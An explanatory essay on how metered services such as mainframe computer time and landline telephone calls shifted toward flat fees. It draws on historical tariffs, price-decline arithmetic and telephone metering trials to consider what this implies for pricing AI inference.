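# How fast metered technologies became unmetered, and what that implies for AI inference

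## Metering, flat fees and base rates

Metered pricing charges customers by how much they use, such as by the minute, megabyte or kilowatt-hour. Companies once sold computer time, telephone calls, bandwidth and data storage this way, but many customers now pay a fixed fee or nothing for them. AI inference, which means running a trained model to produce an answer or carry out a task, is priced both ways. Software developers usually pay by the token, a unit of text of roughly three-quarters of an English word, while most individuals use a free version or a monthly subscription. The older services offer some guide to whether, and how soon, metered pricing will disappear from AI too, but the comparison requires a few definitions, a little arithmetic and a careful choice of cases.

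### The terms, at a launderette

A launderette that charges $4 a wash has a metered price, because the bill rises with each load. If it sells a $30 monthly membership with unlimited washes, that is a flat fee, and the service is unmetered for members because another wash costs them nothing extra. If the $30 covers only ten washes, those ten are an allowance. After the tenth, the membership card may stop working until next month, it may open only the slow machines, or the member may have to pay $4 a load. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) records software companies using all three arrangements. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code stops at its limit, ChatGPT moves the user to a less capable model, and the web-hosting company Vercel bills for the excess.

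The marginal price is what the customer pays for one more wash, which is $4 without a membership and nothing with one. The marginal cost is what that wash costs the launderette in water, power and wear, say $1. The two can differ, so a member may run the machine for a single shirt even though the wash is worth 20 cents to the member and costs the launderette $1.

Three numbers describe nearly every tariff of this kind. Bhargava and Gangwar, in *“Pay as you Go” or “All You can Eat”?*, call the fee F, the allowance Q, and the rate for each unit beyond the allowance s. Paying by the wash is (0, 0, $4), the limited membership is ($30, 10, $4), and an unlimited plan is any plan where s is zero. A tariff with all three numbers above zero is called a three-part tariff, and Lambrecht and Seim, in *Does Uncertainty Matter?*, note its growing popularity in communication and information services.

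A flat fee is one way for customers to stop paying by the wash. They can also buy a washing machine, paying a large sum once and then only for the water and electricity each load uses, which the utilities still meter. Or a landlord can put a machine in the basement and recover the expense through the rent. Odlyzko (2000), *The history of communications and its implications for the Internet*, gives other examples in which someone else pays. Silicon Valley employers hand out free soft drinks, and McDonald's gives away sugar and builds its cost into the price of the coffee. Both still pay according to usage, since the employer buys drinks by the can and McDonald's buys sugar by weight. Odlyzko also asks why Coca-Cola sells no unlimited plan for its vending machines. One obstacle is that a single subscriber could empty the machine for a party, so a flat fee works best where customers cannot easily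 pass on what they get to others.

### Why sellers meter

The simplest reason to meter is that each unit costs money to supply. A flat fee encourages use, and the higher the marginal cost, the more that extra use costs the seller.

Capacity at the busiest hour matters even where the average unit is cheap. An extra wash on a quiet Tuesday costs the launderette a dollar, but on Saturday morning it means turning a customer away or buying another machine. Most of the costs of an electronic network do not depend on traffic, as Odlyzko points out, so spreading the load more evenly saves money. Prices that vary with the time of day do that, while a flat fee gives nobody a reason to come on Tuesday. In *Will Smart Pricing Finally Take Off?*, Odlyzko (2014) argues that flat fees suit wired networks, where capacity keeps growing and the difficulty is to fill it, while wireless networks, which cannot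 carry all the traffic people would like to send, will tend to limit use. Sellers' claims about congestion still deserve some suspicion. Odlyzko cites the head of the American cable industry's association, who conceded in 2013 that the industry's interest in charging by use was not mainly about congestion but about "pricing fairness", which Odlyzko takes to mean more revenue.

Heavy users are another problem for flat fees. A 1905 investigation of New York City's telephone service concluded that unlimited calling was unjust to small users and financially unsound. In 1999 the network researcher Pravin Varaiya made nearly the same complaint about the internet, calling flat-rate access unviable because everyone else subsidized the 20 per cent of users who produced 80 per cent of the traffic. The problem is worse when usage varies more between customers. Diners at a buffet vary little in how much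 they can eat at a sitting, but heavy internet users used a hundred times as much as typical light ones in studies that Bhargava and Gangwar cite.

Metering also lets a seller charge more to the people who value a service most, since they tend to use more of it. A single flat fee for everyone removes that ability.

### Why they stop

Sundararajan's *Nonlinear Pricing of Information Goods* (2004) lists the costs of metering as recording each customer's use, sending itemised bills, handling disputes, correcting errors and losing customers annoyed by those errors. For a seller whose product costs nothing to copy, these may be the only costs that rise with use. Sundararajan proves that such a seller, if it has no competitors, always gains by adding an unlimited flat fee to its metered prices. The proof is based on the heaviest user. If that customer pays $50 a month on the meter and metering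 costs the seller $3, the seller keeps $47. With an unlimited plan at $48, the customer pays less for unlimited use and the seller keeps $48. The argument fails once extra units cost something to supply. Nahata, Ostaszewski and Sahoo's *Buffet Pricing* (1999) allows for production costs and finds that an unlimited fee can still beat a fee plus a unit price, depending on those costs, the transaction costs and the mix of customers.

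It is less clear how much metering costs in practice. In *Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo repeats estimates that billing made up as much as half the cost of a long-distance call. Odlyzko sees only a grain of truth in such stories and doubts that they apply to the internet, where counting is cheap. Bhargava and Gangwar add that firms now record use anyway, for analysis, security and legal reasons, so a flat fee no longer saves them much. The cost of metering has therefore been getting weaker as an explanation for flat fees.

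Customers' dislike of counting has held up better. Szabo's "mental transaction costs" are the effort of deciding whether each small purchase is worth its price, which cheaper computing does not reduce. Few people work out which of their appliances gives the least benefit for its electricity, because the saving is too small to justify the effort. Odlyzko uses the same idea to explain why customers tolerate confusing prices from airlines but not from telephone companies. Around 2000, Americans made about one round trip by air a year, at some $400, and took part in about a dozen phone calls a day, each costing cents or nothing. A flat fee also protects households from unexpectedly large bills, and many people choose one even when a metered plan would cost them less.

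Finally, a seller may charge a flat fee because it wants customers to use its service more. When customers of Lexis-Nexis, a database of legal documents and news, moved from metered charges to a yearly fee, their use rose on average 2.5 times, according to a company speaker whom Odlyzko quotes. However, these customers had chosen to switch, and the company reset each fee every year based partly on past use, so a heavy year could still raise the next bill.

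A flat fee can also raise both use and revenue when customers' tastes stay the same. Odlyzko gives the example of a customer who would download 2 megabytes a month from each of ten websites, and who values the first at 40 cents, the second at 80 cents and so on up to $4.00 for the tenth. At $1 a megabyte she visits only the six sites worth $2 or more to her and pays $12, and no other price per megabyte earns the seller more. A flat fee of $22, the sum of all ten values, earns 83 per cent more. This works only if the seller estimates that sum well, since she would buy nothing at $25, and if the extra traffic costs almost nothing to carry.

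### When a flat fee pays for itself

These considerations meet in one condition. Let F be the flat fee per user, c the seller's cost for one more unit, q the average number of units a user takes under the flat fee, and k the fixed cost of serving a user, such as support and billing. The fee is viable when

F ≥ c × q + k

Here, q is average use after metering ends. A seller who uses the average from the metered years will set the fee too low. Gomes states the same condition in insurance terms, with premiums that must exceed expected claims by a safety margin, and adds a reserve for bad months. If users' habits are independent, the reserve needed per user shrinks as the number of subscribers grows. It does not shrink in the same way if a new feature raises everyone's use at once.

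Suppose a service has 100 subscribers, of whom 90 use 10 units a month and 10 use 200. Total use is 2,900 units a month, an average of 29 per subscriber, and the 10 heavy users account for 69 per cent of it. If a unit costs the seller 50 cents and k is $5.50, a monthly fee of $20 breaks even. Each light user costs the seller $10.50 and overpays by $9.50, while each heavy user costs $105.50 and underpays by $85.50. The overpayments and the underpayments each total $855.

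If the ten heavy users each start using 2,000 units a month for a new purpose, average use rises to 209 units and the break-even fee to $110, even though the other ninety customers use no more than before. To break even at the $20 fee, the seller would need the unit cost to fall 7.2-fold, from 50 cents to about 7 cents. The seller could instead impose an allowance of 200 units, which would bring the average back to 29 without affecting the other ninety customers. A return to metering, in which a seller replaces an unlimited offer with allowances or unit charges, can therefore happen while unit costs are still falling, if average use rises faster than they fall.

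The break-even fee also rises when light users leave. If half of them switch to a cheaper metered rival, the average among the remaining users in the original example rises from 29 to about 45, and the break-even fee from $20 to nearly $28, which gives the remaining light users more reason to leave.

Real gaps between fee and use can be wider than these. Gomes describes a subscriber to Claude Code's Max plan, which costs $100 or $200 a month, whose work was mistakenly billed to a metered account and came to roughly $1,800 in two days at Anthropic's posted token prices. The company's own cost is lower and private, so outsiders can't tell from the price list how much of the cost of serving such a customer the fee covers.

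### Measuring how fast a price falls

If a price goes from P₀ to P₁ over n years, the average yearly decline d and the halving time h, the years the price takes to fall by half at that rate, are

d = 1 − (P₁ / P₀)^(1/n)

h = n × ln 2 / ln(P₀ / P₁)

Because yearly declines compound, a price that drops 90 per cent in ten years falls by 21 per cent a year, not 9, and halves about every three years.

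The choice of price series can change the estimated rate of decline a good deal. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. Those prices imply a decline of 9.6 per cent a year and a halving time of 6.9 years. In 2013 dollars, however, the 1956 price was about $1,910, which raises the annual decline to 12.7 per cent and shortens the halving time to 5.1 years. Changes in quality are harder to correct for. A television set from one decade is not the same good as a set from another, and Farmer and Lafond did not adjust for such changes because the work would have been prohibitive.

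They write the trend as p(t) = p₀ × e^(μt), where μ is the yearly change in ln p. The yearly decline is 1 − e^μ and the halving time is ln 2 / (−μ). The table converts four of their rates into yearly declines and halving times, and shows how long each would take to produce the 7.2-fold fall in the subscription example.

| Technology | μ | Yearly decline | Halving time | Time for a 7.2-fold fall |
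|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | −0.58 | 44% | 1.2 years | 3.4 years |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 39% | 1.4 years | 4 years |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 10% | 6.9 years | 20 years |
| Milk (US) | −0.02 | 2% | 35 years | 99 years |

These averages leave out variation from year to year. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the faster a technology's cost fell, the more its rate of decline varied.

### Learning from past cases

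A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to help predict it, and a base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in that class. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recounts learning to use them on a textbook project in the 1970s. His team guessed it would finish in about two years. When Kahneman asked the team's curriculum expert about similar teams, the expert said that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight years. Kahneman calls the accuracy of that forecast a fluke, but argues that the method shows roughly where the answer lies if the reference class is properly chosen.

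The difficulty in studying metering is choosing the right cases. Computer time, phone calls, bandwidth and storage come to mind because their meters disappeared, or seemed to. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how such a list can mislead. Scholars had studied a handful of fast-growing countries, including Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, noticed that all of them had kept labour unions weak, and concluded that repressing labour helped growth. When Geddes scored repression across the developing world, including slow-growing countries, it accounted for 7 per cent of the variation in growth, and the slope was slightly negative. The earlier studies had shown what the successes had in common, but not whether the failures had it too.

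Careful studies also filter their samples, though more mildly. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, chosen mainly by data availability, and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. This suited their aim of forecasting technologies that do improve. But the remaining 53 are not, on their own, evidence that technologies in general get cheaper, because they were selected for having improved.

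A list that includes only services that lost their meters therefore cannot give the chance that a metered service will lose its own, because every service on the list did. Without a comparison to services that stayed metered, as electricity and water mostly have, it also cannot show that steep price declines end metering. It can be used to compare the listed services with one another, for instance on how long each took to lose its meter, but those durations are too short on average, because a service that will lose its meter in twenty years is not on the list yet. Kahneman's figure of seven to ten years had the same flaw, since it described only the teams that finished.

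## Computer time on mainframes

Computer time is counted among the services that became unmetered, but most companies that sold it by the hour kept charging that way until their customers bought small computers of their own and left. In 2006 a new kind of seller began renting out machines by the hour, and many businesses went back to paying by the unit.

### Renting a machine, or a share of one

When computers reached businesses in the mid-1950s, most users rented them from the manufacturer. IBM charged a three-part tariff, in which the usual monthly rent covered about 176 hours, or one working shift, and customers who ran the machine into the evening paid extra.

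Firms with too little work to keep a machine busy sent that work to a service bureau. IBM had opened its first bureau in 1932, for punched-card work, according to Campbell-Kelly's *The Rise, Fall, and Resurrection of Software as a Service* (2009). Customers dropped off their data and came back later for the results. A bureau tended to cost more per transaction than an in-house machine, so it suited firms with few transactions. Automatic Data Processing (ADP), which began in New Jersey in 1949, ran payrolls and collected its customers' time sheets by van. Such firms charged by the unit of work, for instance by the pay cheque (*Software delivery and pricing*). About 800 bureaus earned a total of $650 million in 1966, according to History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing*.

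Time-sharing, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated in November 1961, let many people use one computer at once. The computer switched between users so quickly that they each seemed to have it to themselves. Customers of the first commercial services, which opened in 1965, dialled in from a teletypewriter that printed ten characters a second. *All About Computer Time-Sharing Services* (1970), a buyer's guide from Datapro Research, makes the economic case that a small piece of a large computer usually cost less than a large piece of a small one. Salesmen compared the business to electricity supply and promised a "computer utility".

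### What an hour cost

The guide lists the rates of 50 firms in October 1970. Most charged for connect time (the hours a terminal stayed on the line), for processor time (the minutes or seconds the computer spent on the user's program) and for the characters a user kept in storage. These are four of the larger firms:

| Firm | Connect hour | Processor time | Storage, per month | Monthly minimum |
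|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Electric (MARK II) | $7 | $0.33 per "computer resource unit" | $1.50 per 6,000 characters | $100 |
| Tymshare | $13–16 | $2.40 a minute | $1 per 1,000 characters | $80 |
| Service Bureau Corporation (IBM) | $11 | $9 a minute | not stated | $100 |
| Computer Sciences Corporation | $11 | $30 a minute | $1 per 3,072 characters | $50 |

The processor rates are hard to compare because the machines ran at different speeds and General Electric's unit combined several resources. The guide advised customers to run the same test program on each service and compare the bills.

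Suppose a Tymshare customer connected for 20 hours a month at the $13 rate, used five minutes of processor time and stored 20,000 characters, or perhaps eight typed pages. The customer would have paid $260 for connection, $12 for processing and $20 for storage, a total of $292. People type and think far more slowly than a computer calculates, so a user could run up a large connect charge while using very little processor time.

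Sellers based these rates only loosely on costs. In a discussion recorded by the Computer History Museum (2009), a former General Electric manager called processor time the expensive part. Another veteran recalled that his firm had simply added $5 an hour for connect time without anyone thinking about it.

Connect charges also rewarded suppliers for poor service. As more users joined a system, its responses slowed, so each job took longer and used more connect time. The Datapro guide remarks that the overloaded hours that frustrated users were highly profitable for suppliers. It also warns managers that staff would use the terminals for sums they could do on a slide rule, and that the bill could grow beyond anything managers had imagined.

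A few firms sold access for a flat fee. Tel-A-Data, a Miami company that specialised in standard business programs, charged $1,000 a month for connect and processor time, with storage extra. System Development Corporation in California sold unlimited use during a four-hour day for $2,000 a month. Its ordinary rate was $23 an hour with no charge for processing, so one terminal connected for all four hours on 22 working days would have cost $2,024. The flat fee therefore capped the bill for a customer with a single terminal but saved almost nothing. Neither offer spread to the large national services.

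The large services instead varied their prices by time of day to fill their quiet hours. From April 1972, General Electric (1972) took 40 per cent off processing charges for jobs that could wait about three hours, and 60 per cent off for jobs left overnight. *The Era of Fragmentation, Part 1* (2020) describes how the same incentive led to two services for owners of home computers, CompuServe and The Source, which both opened in the summer of 1979. They sold households the evening hours that businesses left idle. CompuServe charged $12.50 an hour for a slow connection in the daytime and $6 in the evening, billed by the minute, according to an undated price list.

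### Charging one's own departments

Universities and large firms that had their own computers often metered them too, billing each department for what it used, a practice known as charge-back. In 1971 Stanford's campus centre charged $10 per processor minute and $3.50 per terminal hour. In 1974 the University of Utah Computer Center offered teaching departments a simple time-sharing service at $1 per connect hour, and estimated that a typical student session cost about 35 cents.

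Charge-back discouraged departments from using the computer even when it was idle. The university paid for the machine whether or not anyone used it, so an extra hour at those times cost it almost nothing. At busy times the charge was useful, because one person's job delayed another's. Charge-back could also fail to cover the computer's costs. Harvard's computing centre lost $1.6 million in seven years, and in 1971 it returned its rented machines to their manufacturers and bought time from outside services.

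A fixed rate for computer time is too high when the machine is idle and too low when it is crowded. Ivan Sutherland, a computer scientist then at Harvard, tried an auction instead and described it in *A futures market in computer time* (1968). Users bid for blocks of time on a shared computer in a play currency called yen, so popular hours cost more than unpopular ones. More important projects received more yen, which gave them better access. Users got their yen back once the booked time had passed. This avoided a problem with monthly budgets, where use rose and fell over the month as people spent or hoarded what they had left.

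Shneidman, Ng and colleagues conclude in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that projects to allocate computing through markets recur every few years without catching on in practice. One later scheme did run on a large scale. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2025) describes regular auctions in which users inside an organisation bid for long-term quotas of computing. The operator sets minimum prices according to how busy each group of machines is, which steers bidders towards idle ones.

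### The falling price of computation

The best long series for the cost of computing comes from Nordhaus (2007), *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*. It measures the inflation-adjusted cost of a fixed amount of calculation, with speed expressed relative to a person calculating by hand. Nordhaus estimated the speed of machines built between the Second World War and about 1975 from their memory, word length, calculation time and the time they took to read and print data, and used standard test programs for later machines. The cost includes operating expenses and the purchase price, which is spread over the machine's life assuming 2,000 hours of use a year.

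Joining different tests over so many decades could introduce a large error, so Nordhaus checked his index by having a personal computer carry out billions of additions and multiplications. The computer was about 470 billion times as powerful as a person with pencil and paper, compared with 410 billion times in his index.

He found that the real price fell 37 per cent a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64 per cent a year afterwards. These are logarithmic rates, like Farmer and Lafond's, and convert to declines of 31 and 47 per cent a year, with halving times of 1.9 and 1.1 years. His estimates by decade, converted in the same way, are less steady:

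| Period | Yearly decline in the real price of computation | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 52% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 years |

The personal computer drove time-sharing out of business in the decade when the price of computation was falling most slowly, so a record rate of decline cannot explain why computer time stopped being metered. Nordhaus does not settle what caused the slowdown.

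The series is also a poor guide to what time-sharing customers paid. Most firms in the 1970 guide charged between $7 and $13 a connect hour, and *All About Computer Time Sharing Services* (1971), a later edition, gives a usual range of $5 to $15. By the early 1980s, according to Campbell-Kelly, the range was $10 to $20. Consumer prices rose about two and a half times between 1970 and 1983. If a typical hour went from $10 to $15, its real price fell by about 40 per cent, or some 4 per cent a year, while Nordhaus's rates imply that the cost of computation fell by a factor of about 35. The comparison is rough, because an hour in 1983 came with a faster computer, a screen in place of a teletypewriter and better software, but much of the fall in computing costs did not show up in the hourly charge.

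The US government's price index for computers and peripherals fell by 17 per cent a year in real terms between 1969 and 2004, while Nordhaus's measure fell by 40 per cent a year over nearly the same period. One reason for the gap is that a computer includes parts other than the processor, such as the disk drives and the case, which got cheaper more slowly. In late 2005 a Dell desktop computer cost $809, of which the processor accounted for $218.

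### Buying the machine

Growth in time-sharing was uneven. Datapro's 1970 guide puts revenue at about $70 million in 1968, though History of Computer Communications gives only $20 million. The 1970 recession hit the industry hard, because customers could cut spending by logging on less. By December 1970, almost half of the nearly 200 companies in the business a year earlier had closed, merged or given up time-sharing. Shares in University Computing, one of the best-known firms, fell from $186 to $17.

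The surviving time-sharing firms recovered. *All About Time Sharing and Remote Computing Services* (1976) counted more than 100 firms, some growing by as much as 50 per cent a year. Datamation (1980) reported that Tymshare's revenue rose 29 per cent to $193 million in 1979. According to the market-research firm INPUT (1980), 17 large vendors had combined revenue of $870 million that year from remote computing, the broader business of selling processing over communications lines.

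*Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965-1985* (Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz, 2008) concludes that time-sharing was a major part of the computer services industry until the early 1980s, when the personal computer made it obsolescent. Campbell-Kelly (2009) dates the collapse to around 1983–84 and notes that a regular user paid perhaps $300 a month, so a personal computer paid for itself in well under a year. At that rate, a $2,500 machine would take a little over eight months. Personal computers also responded instantly and needed no telephone line.

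Customers who bought the machine no longer paid metered charges. Each additional hour of computing was practically free, as it is today for someone who runs an AI model on their own computer. Sellers didn't have to offer unlimited use or worry whether a flat fee covered the heaviest customers, because each buyer paid for one machine and could use no more computing than it supplied.

Buying a computer paid off soonest for heavy users. If the $2,500 computer lasted three years, it was cheaper than any time-sharing bill above about $69 a month. Someone who connected for three or four hours a month paid less by staying with time-sharing. Time-sharing firms therefore risked losing their best customers first, whereas a seller with a flat fee tends to lose its lightest users to a metered rival.

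Whether to buy a computer or keep paying for shared time depended on how the price of the smallest useful one compared with a year or two of bills. The cost per calculation could fall for decades without changing that comparison much, as long as manufacturers put the cheaper computing into machines that only large organisations could afford. The personal computer reversed the rule in Datapro's guide that a share of a big machine was the better buy.

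Sources differ on how much the personal computer contributed to the decline of timesharing. The Computer History Museum's *Timesharing as a Business* attributes Tymshare's decline to minicomputers, cabinet-sized machines that a single department could buy, and to the recession of the early 1980s. In the museum's *Timesharing/Remote Processing Services Session 11* (2009), one timesharing pioneer blames the personal computer for the industry's end. INPUT's *Successful RCS Strategies for the Mid-1980s* (1984) suggests that customers bought both kinds of machine for the reasons they had once bought remote computing, namely low cost, local control and computing power on site.

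INPUT also found that personal computers had first taken mainly analytical jobs, such as financial modelling, budgeting and graphics. Sales of plain computing power were no longer growing fast, but sales of searchable databases, which a customer could not reproduce by buying a computer, were growing strongly. This helps explain why INPUT's figure for remote computing revenue was still $5.2 billion in 1983, the year Campbell-Kelly says the industry began to die. INPUT's total also included payroll, databases and other specialised services, so it could keep rising after ordinary time-sharing had stalled.

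The time from first sale to the first mainstream unmetered offer depends on the start and end points chosen. Sixteen years passed between the first commercial time-sharing services in 1965 and the IBM PC in 1981. Starting instead from IBM's first service bureau gives 49 years, while counting from 1965 to the Apple I of 1976, a hobbyist's machine, gives 11. The 16-year figure compares the two most similar products, since both let one person use a computer interactively through a keyboard.

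### What happened to use

Nobody can say how much computer use grew in hours, because time-sharing firms counted hours for billing and owners of personal computers had no reason to. The available figures are for capacity. In Datapro's 1970 guide, the 42 firms that stated a total claimed a combined capacity of about 7,600 simultaneous users. INPUT counted 4 million personal computers installed in 1983. Many of those computers sat idle for most of the day, and the two figures are 13 years apart, but a gap of more than 500-fold leaves little doubt that use grew.

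The figures cannot show that the growth happened because an extra hour was free. Personal computers also responded faster than dialled-in terminals, ran new kinds of software, and were falling in price.

The evidence is slightly better on the reverse question, whether renting time had earlier held back purchases of computers. Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz examined yearly shipments of computer systems in 1958–78, allowing for changes in the economy and in the average price of a system. Shipments grew by about 20 per cent a year before time-sharing and 11 per cent a year after 1965. A one per cent rise in price went with a fall of about 0.4 per cent in shipments. The slowdown is consistent with some firms renting time instead of buying a machine, but Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz say it does not prove that they did. They had only 21 yearly observations, and IBM introduced its System/360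 family, which reshaped the market, at almost the same time as the first time-sharing services appeared.

### Renting by the hour again

In August 2006 Amazon began renting out servers over the internet at 10 cents an hour, or about $73 for a server left on all month. Each server looks like a complete computer to the customer but is usually a share of a larger one in Amazon's data centre. Under hourly billing, a six-minute job cost as much as a full hour. Amazon and Google moved to billing by the second in the autumn of 2017, generally with a one-minute minimum.

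Businesses could still buy their own computers, so they returned to metered computing by choice, unlike customers whose unlimited plan is withdrawn. Campbell-Kelly explains that the conditions that killed time-sharing had reversed. Hardware was cheaper than ever, but keeping servers secure and up to date had become complicated and expensive, while communication cost almost nothing. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, find that the price of computation itself kept falling rapidly once cloud computing and new types of chip are taken into account, with a slowdown only since the mid-2010s.

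Metering also suits businesses whose computing needs vary. A hundred servers for one hour cost the same as one server for a hundred hours, so a company can finish a large job in an afternoon without buying a hundred machines. The advantage is smaller for a steady load. Cloud companies give discounts to customers who commit to one or three years of use, which is partly a return to the old monthly rental. They also sell spare capacity cheaply but can take it back at short notice. Amazon began selling such capacity through bidding in 2009 and stopped requiring bids in 2017.

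The customers who still pay for computer time by the unit are therefore mostly businesses, along with universities and public bodies that rent servers. Someone reading a website on a phone owns the phone and usually pays the site nothing, while the company that runs the site may pay for its servers by the second and recover the money from advertisers.

Payroll processors such as ADP never stopped charging by the unit of work. ADP was still the world's largest payroll processor in 2009, when it prepared the pay of one in six American workers. These firms' customers could easily have afforded a computer by then, but they were paying to have someone else do the payroll.

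## Landline telephone calls

Telephone companies first charged a flat fee for local calls, and most countries later metered them. Long-distance calls were metered from the start, and in the United States they stayed metered until the early 2000s. For decades, American companies used the income from long-distance calls to hold down the flat fee for local ones.

### A flat fee for want of a meter

In 1877 the company that held the Bell patents leased telephones in pairs, one for each end of a private line, at $20 a year for social use and $40 for business. Exchanges, which could connect any subscriber to any other, soon replaced private lines, but the flat fee stayed because, according to Odlyzko, nobody yet had an economical way to count local calls. Sellers sometimes limited use by contract rather than by metering. In 1889 British postal officials reprimanded a subscriber in Leicester for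 telephoning the fire brigade about a blaze at someone else's premises, because the contract covered only the subscriber's own affairs.

Flat fees suited early telephone exchanges poorly because the cost of serving each subscriber rose as the exchange grew. In 1900 basic service in New York City cost about $20 a month, half the average household's income. The Bell companies had found in the 1880s that metered rates were more profitable in large cities, and they tried to switch customers to them. When they did so in Rochester, New York, in November 1886, almost every subscriber cancelled, and the boycott lasted until the flat fee returned in May 1888.

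Bell still charged by the call in many places when its monopoly ended in 1894. Independent companies then entered the market with lower prices and flat fees, and Bell had to respond with both. The average price of its local service fell from over $70 a year in 1894 to about $31 in 1910, or roughly 5 per cent a year. Odlyzko cites the economic historians Nix and Gabel, who found that more of Bell's customers had flat fees where the independents held more of the market. This doesn't prove that competition caused the change, because the independents may have done best in towns that already disliked metering. In Rochester, customers wanted flat fees before they had a rival company to turn to.

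Flat local fees continued after the competition ended, with New York and Chicago the main exceptions. Martins-Filho and Mayo (1993) cite a 1989 survey in which nearly 75 per cent of American residential subscribers and almost half of business subscribers paid nothing extra for a local call. According to the Cato Institute's *What Happens When Local Phone Service Is Deregulated?*, most states still controlled the price of a basic line with unlimited local calls in 2012.

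### Britain ends the flat rate

Most other countries later began to meter local calls, at first by the call and then by its length as well. Odlyzko reports that when the British Post Office, which ran the telephones, started charging for local calls in 1920, the number of calls per line fell by about a third. The fall began before the charges did, and calls per line then declined steadily for a long time. Profits from the mail had been covering the telephone service's losses.

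London's last year of flat-rate service ended on 31 March 1921, according to Hansard's *London Telephone Area Receipts* (1924). Shortly before the change, the Postmaster-General told MPs that 90 per cent of subscribers already paid by the call (Hansard, *Telephone Service*). The other 10 per cent, who paid a flat rate, made about 40 per cent of the 850 million calls in the year to March 1920. On average, each therefore made about six times as many calls as a metered subscriber.

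These figures make it unlikely that the end of the flat rate caused the whole fall. If metered subscribers had kept calling as before, flat-rate subscribers would have had to cut their calls by more than 80 per cent for the total to fall by a third. Metered subscribers probably cut back too. The Post Office was raising its telephone rates at the time, and the Postmaster-General said that a trade depression was already reducing calls.

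By then, counting calls was cheap. The Post Office expected to need 150 more staff to register calls and collect charges, at £23,000 a year. Flat-rate subscribers had been making about 340 million calls, so the added cost was about a sixtieth of a penny per call, against a charge of 1½d. But one MP, in Hansard (1921), cited the difficulty of checking the number of calls as a reason to keep a fixed rate for unlimited service.

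The change raised bills most for heavy users. The Liverpool Co-operative Society, for example, expected its yearly bill to rise from £536 to £1,042. Over the following year 64,000 subscribers gave up the telephone, 29,000 of them because of the higher cost, while 71,500 joined, according to Hansard (1922). The government then cut the local charge from 1½d to 1¼d and forecast 5 per cent more calls, which implies a price elasticity of only about 0.3.

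Subscriptions recovered without a return to flat fees. Between the year to March 1921 and the year to March 1924, London's receipts rose 64 per cent and its lines 29 per cent. Hansard (1931) gives the number of telephones in private houses as 158,000 in July 1922, when the Post Office introduced a special residential tariff, and 536,000 in 1931, a growth rate of about 15 per cent a year. Calls per line were lower under metering, but households still subscribed once the rental came down. Subscribers later had an allowance of free calls, which the government announced it would abolish in 1957 (Hansard, 1957).

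### Calling in seven countries

By 1997 Americans spent far more time on the telephone than people in other rich countries. Odlyzko compares the minutes of calls per person with the telephone industry's revenue as a share of national income. The table also gives the price of a local call around 1979, in Australian cents, from a list that Australia's telephone company compiled. *Universal Measured Service of Local Telecommunications Services* (Brander, Hartwick and MacKinnon, 1981) reproduced the list for the Canadian government.

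| Country | Minutes per person per day, 1997 | Revenue as share of GDP, 1997 | Charge for a local call, about 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.9 | 2.86% | mostly none for households |
| Sweden | 20.7 | 2.05% | 3.5 cents, any length |
| Finland | 16.6 | 2.52% | 6 cents, any length |
| Switzerland | 13.0 | 2.66% | 3.2 cents for 3 minutes |
| United Kingdom | 12.7 | 2.51% | 5.8 cents for 2 minutes at peak times |
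| France | 10.6 | 1.93% | 9.8 cents, any length |
| Japan | 10.6 | 2.06% | 4.4 cents for 3 minutes |

Americans made 2.9 times as many minutes of calls as the British but spent only a 14 per cent larger share of national income on telephone service. Odlyzko attributes the gap to how pricing and culture interacted, and concludes that flat fees did the industry little harm. In a later message to network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) says that for almost a century the United States spent a larger share of its income on telecommunications than the countries that metered calls.

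The comparison covers one year and seven countries that differ in many ways besides local pricing, including the price of long-distance calls. The metered countries also vary widely. In 1979, Sweden and France both charged by the call, regardless of length, but a call in France cost nearly three times as much, and the French later talked for about half as long. That fits an ordinary response to price. But Switzerland charged less than Sweden for a short call and had much lower use, perhaps partly because its calls were timed.

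Odlyzko looked for careful studies of what happened when countries moved from flat to metered pricing for local calls and found almost none. Better evidence comes from American companies that tested the change.

### The measured-service trials

In the 1970s American telephone companies wanted to meter local calls, a practice they called measured service. Brander et al. give three reasons: new competitors were undercutting the long-distance prices that subsidised local service, computers had begun to hold local lines open for hours, and electronic exchanges had made measurement cheap. General Telephone and Electronics (GTE), which operated many local networks outside the Bell System, put the cost of measuring a call at between 0.1 and 0.6 cents.

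GTE ran the best-known experiment with metered local calls in three Illinois towns, Jacksonville, Clinton and Tuscola. Local calls there were free until mid-1977, when GTE began charging 2 cents a call plus 1 cent a minute in one town, and 1.5 cents a minute with no charge per call in the other two. From mid-1979 all three paid 2.5 cents a call and 1 cent a minute, with discounts of 20 per cent in the evening and 50 per cent at night. Regulators capped the monthly bill at $19, so customers who reached the cap paid nothing for further calls that month.

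The estimate that Brander and his co-authors consider the best available is that the final tariff cut calls by 14.5 per cent and minutes by 18.8 per cent. Part of that drop was calling that shifted to households that shared a party line and still paid a flat fee. Without that shift, calls fell by about 12 per cent and minutes by about 14 per cent.

Park, Wetzel and Mitchell (1982), in *Charging for Local Telephone Calls*, estimated price elasticities of about 0.1 or less from the same experiment, and Mitchell, Wetzel and Park (1983), in *Price Elasticities for Local Telephone Calls*, published the result in an economics journal. An elasticity of 0.1 sounds too small to produce a fall of nearly a fifth. But elasticity compares percentage changes, and a rise from zero to any price at all has no percentage. An earlier version of the model, which Brander and his co-authors set out, is easier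 to interpret:

Q = A × e^(−0.096P)

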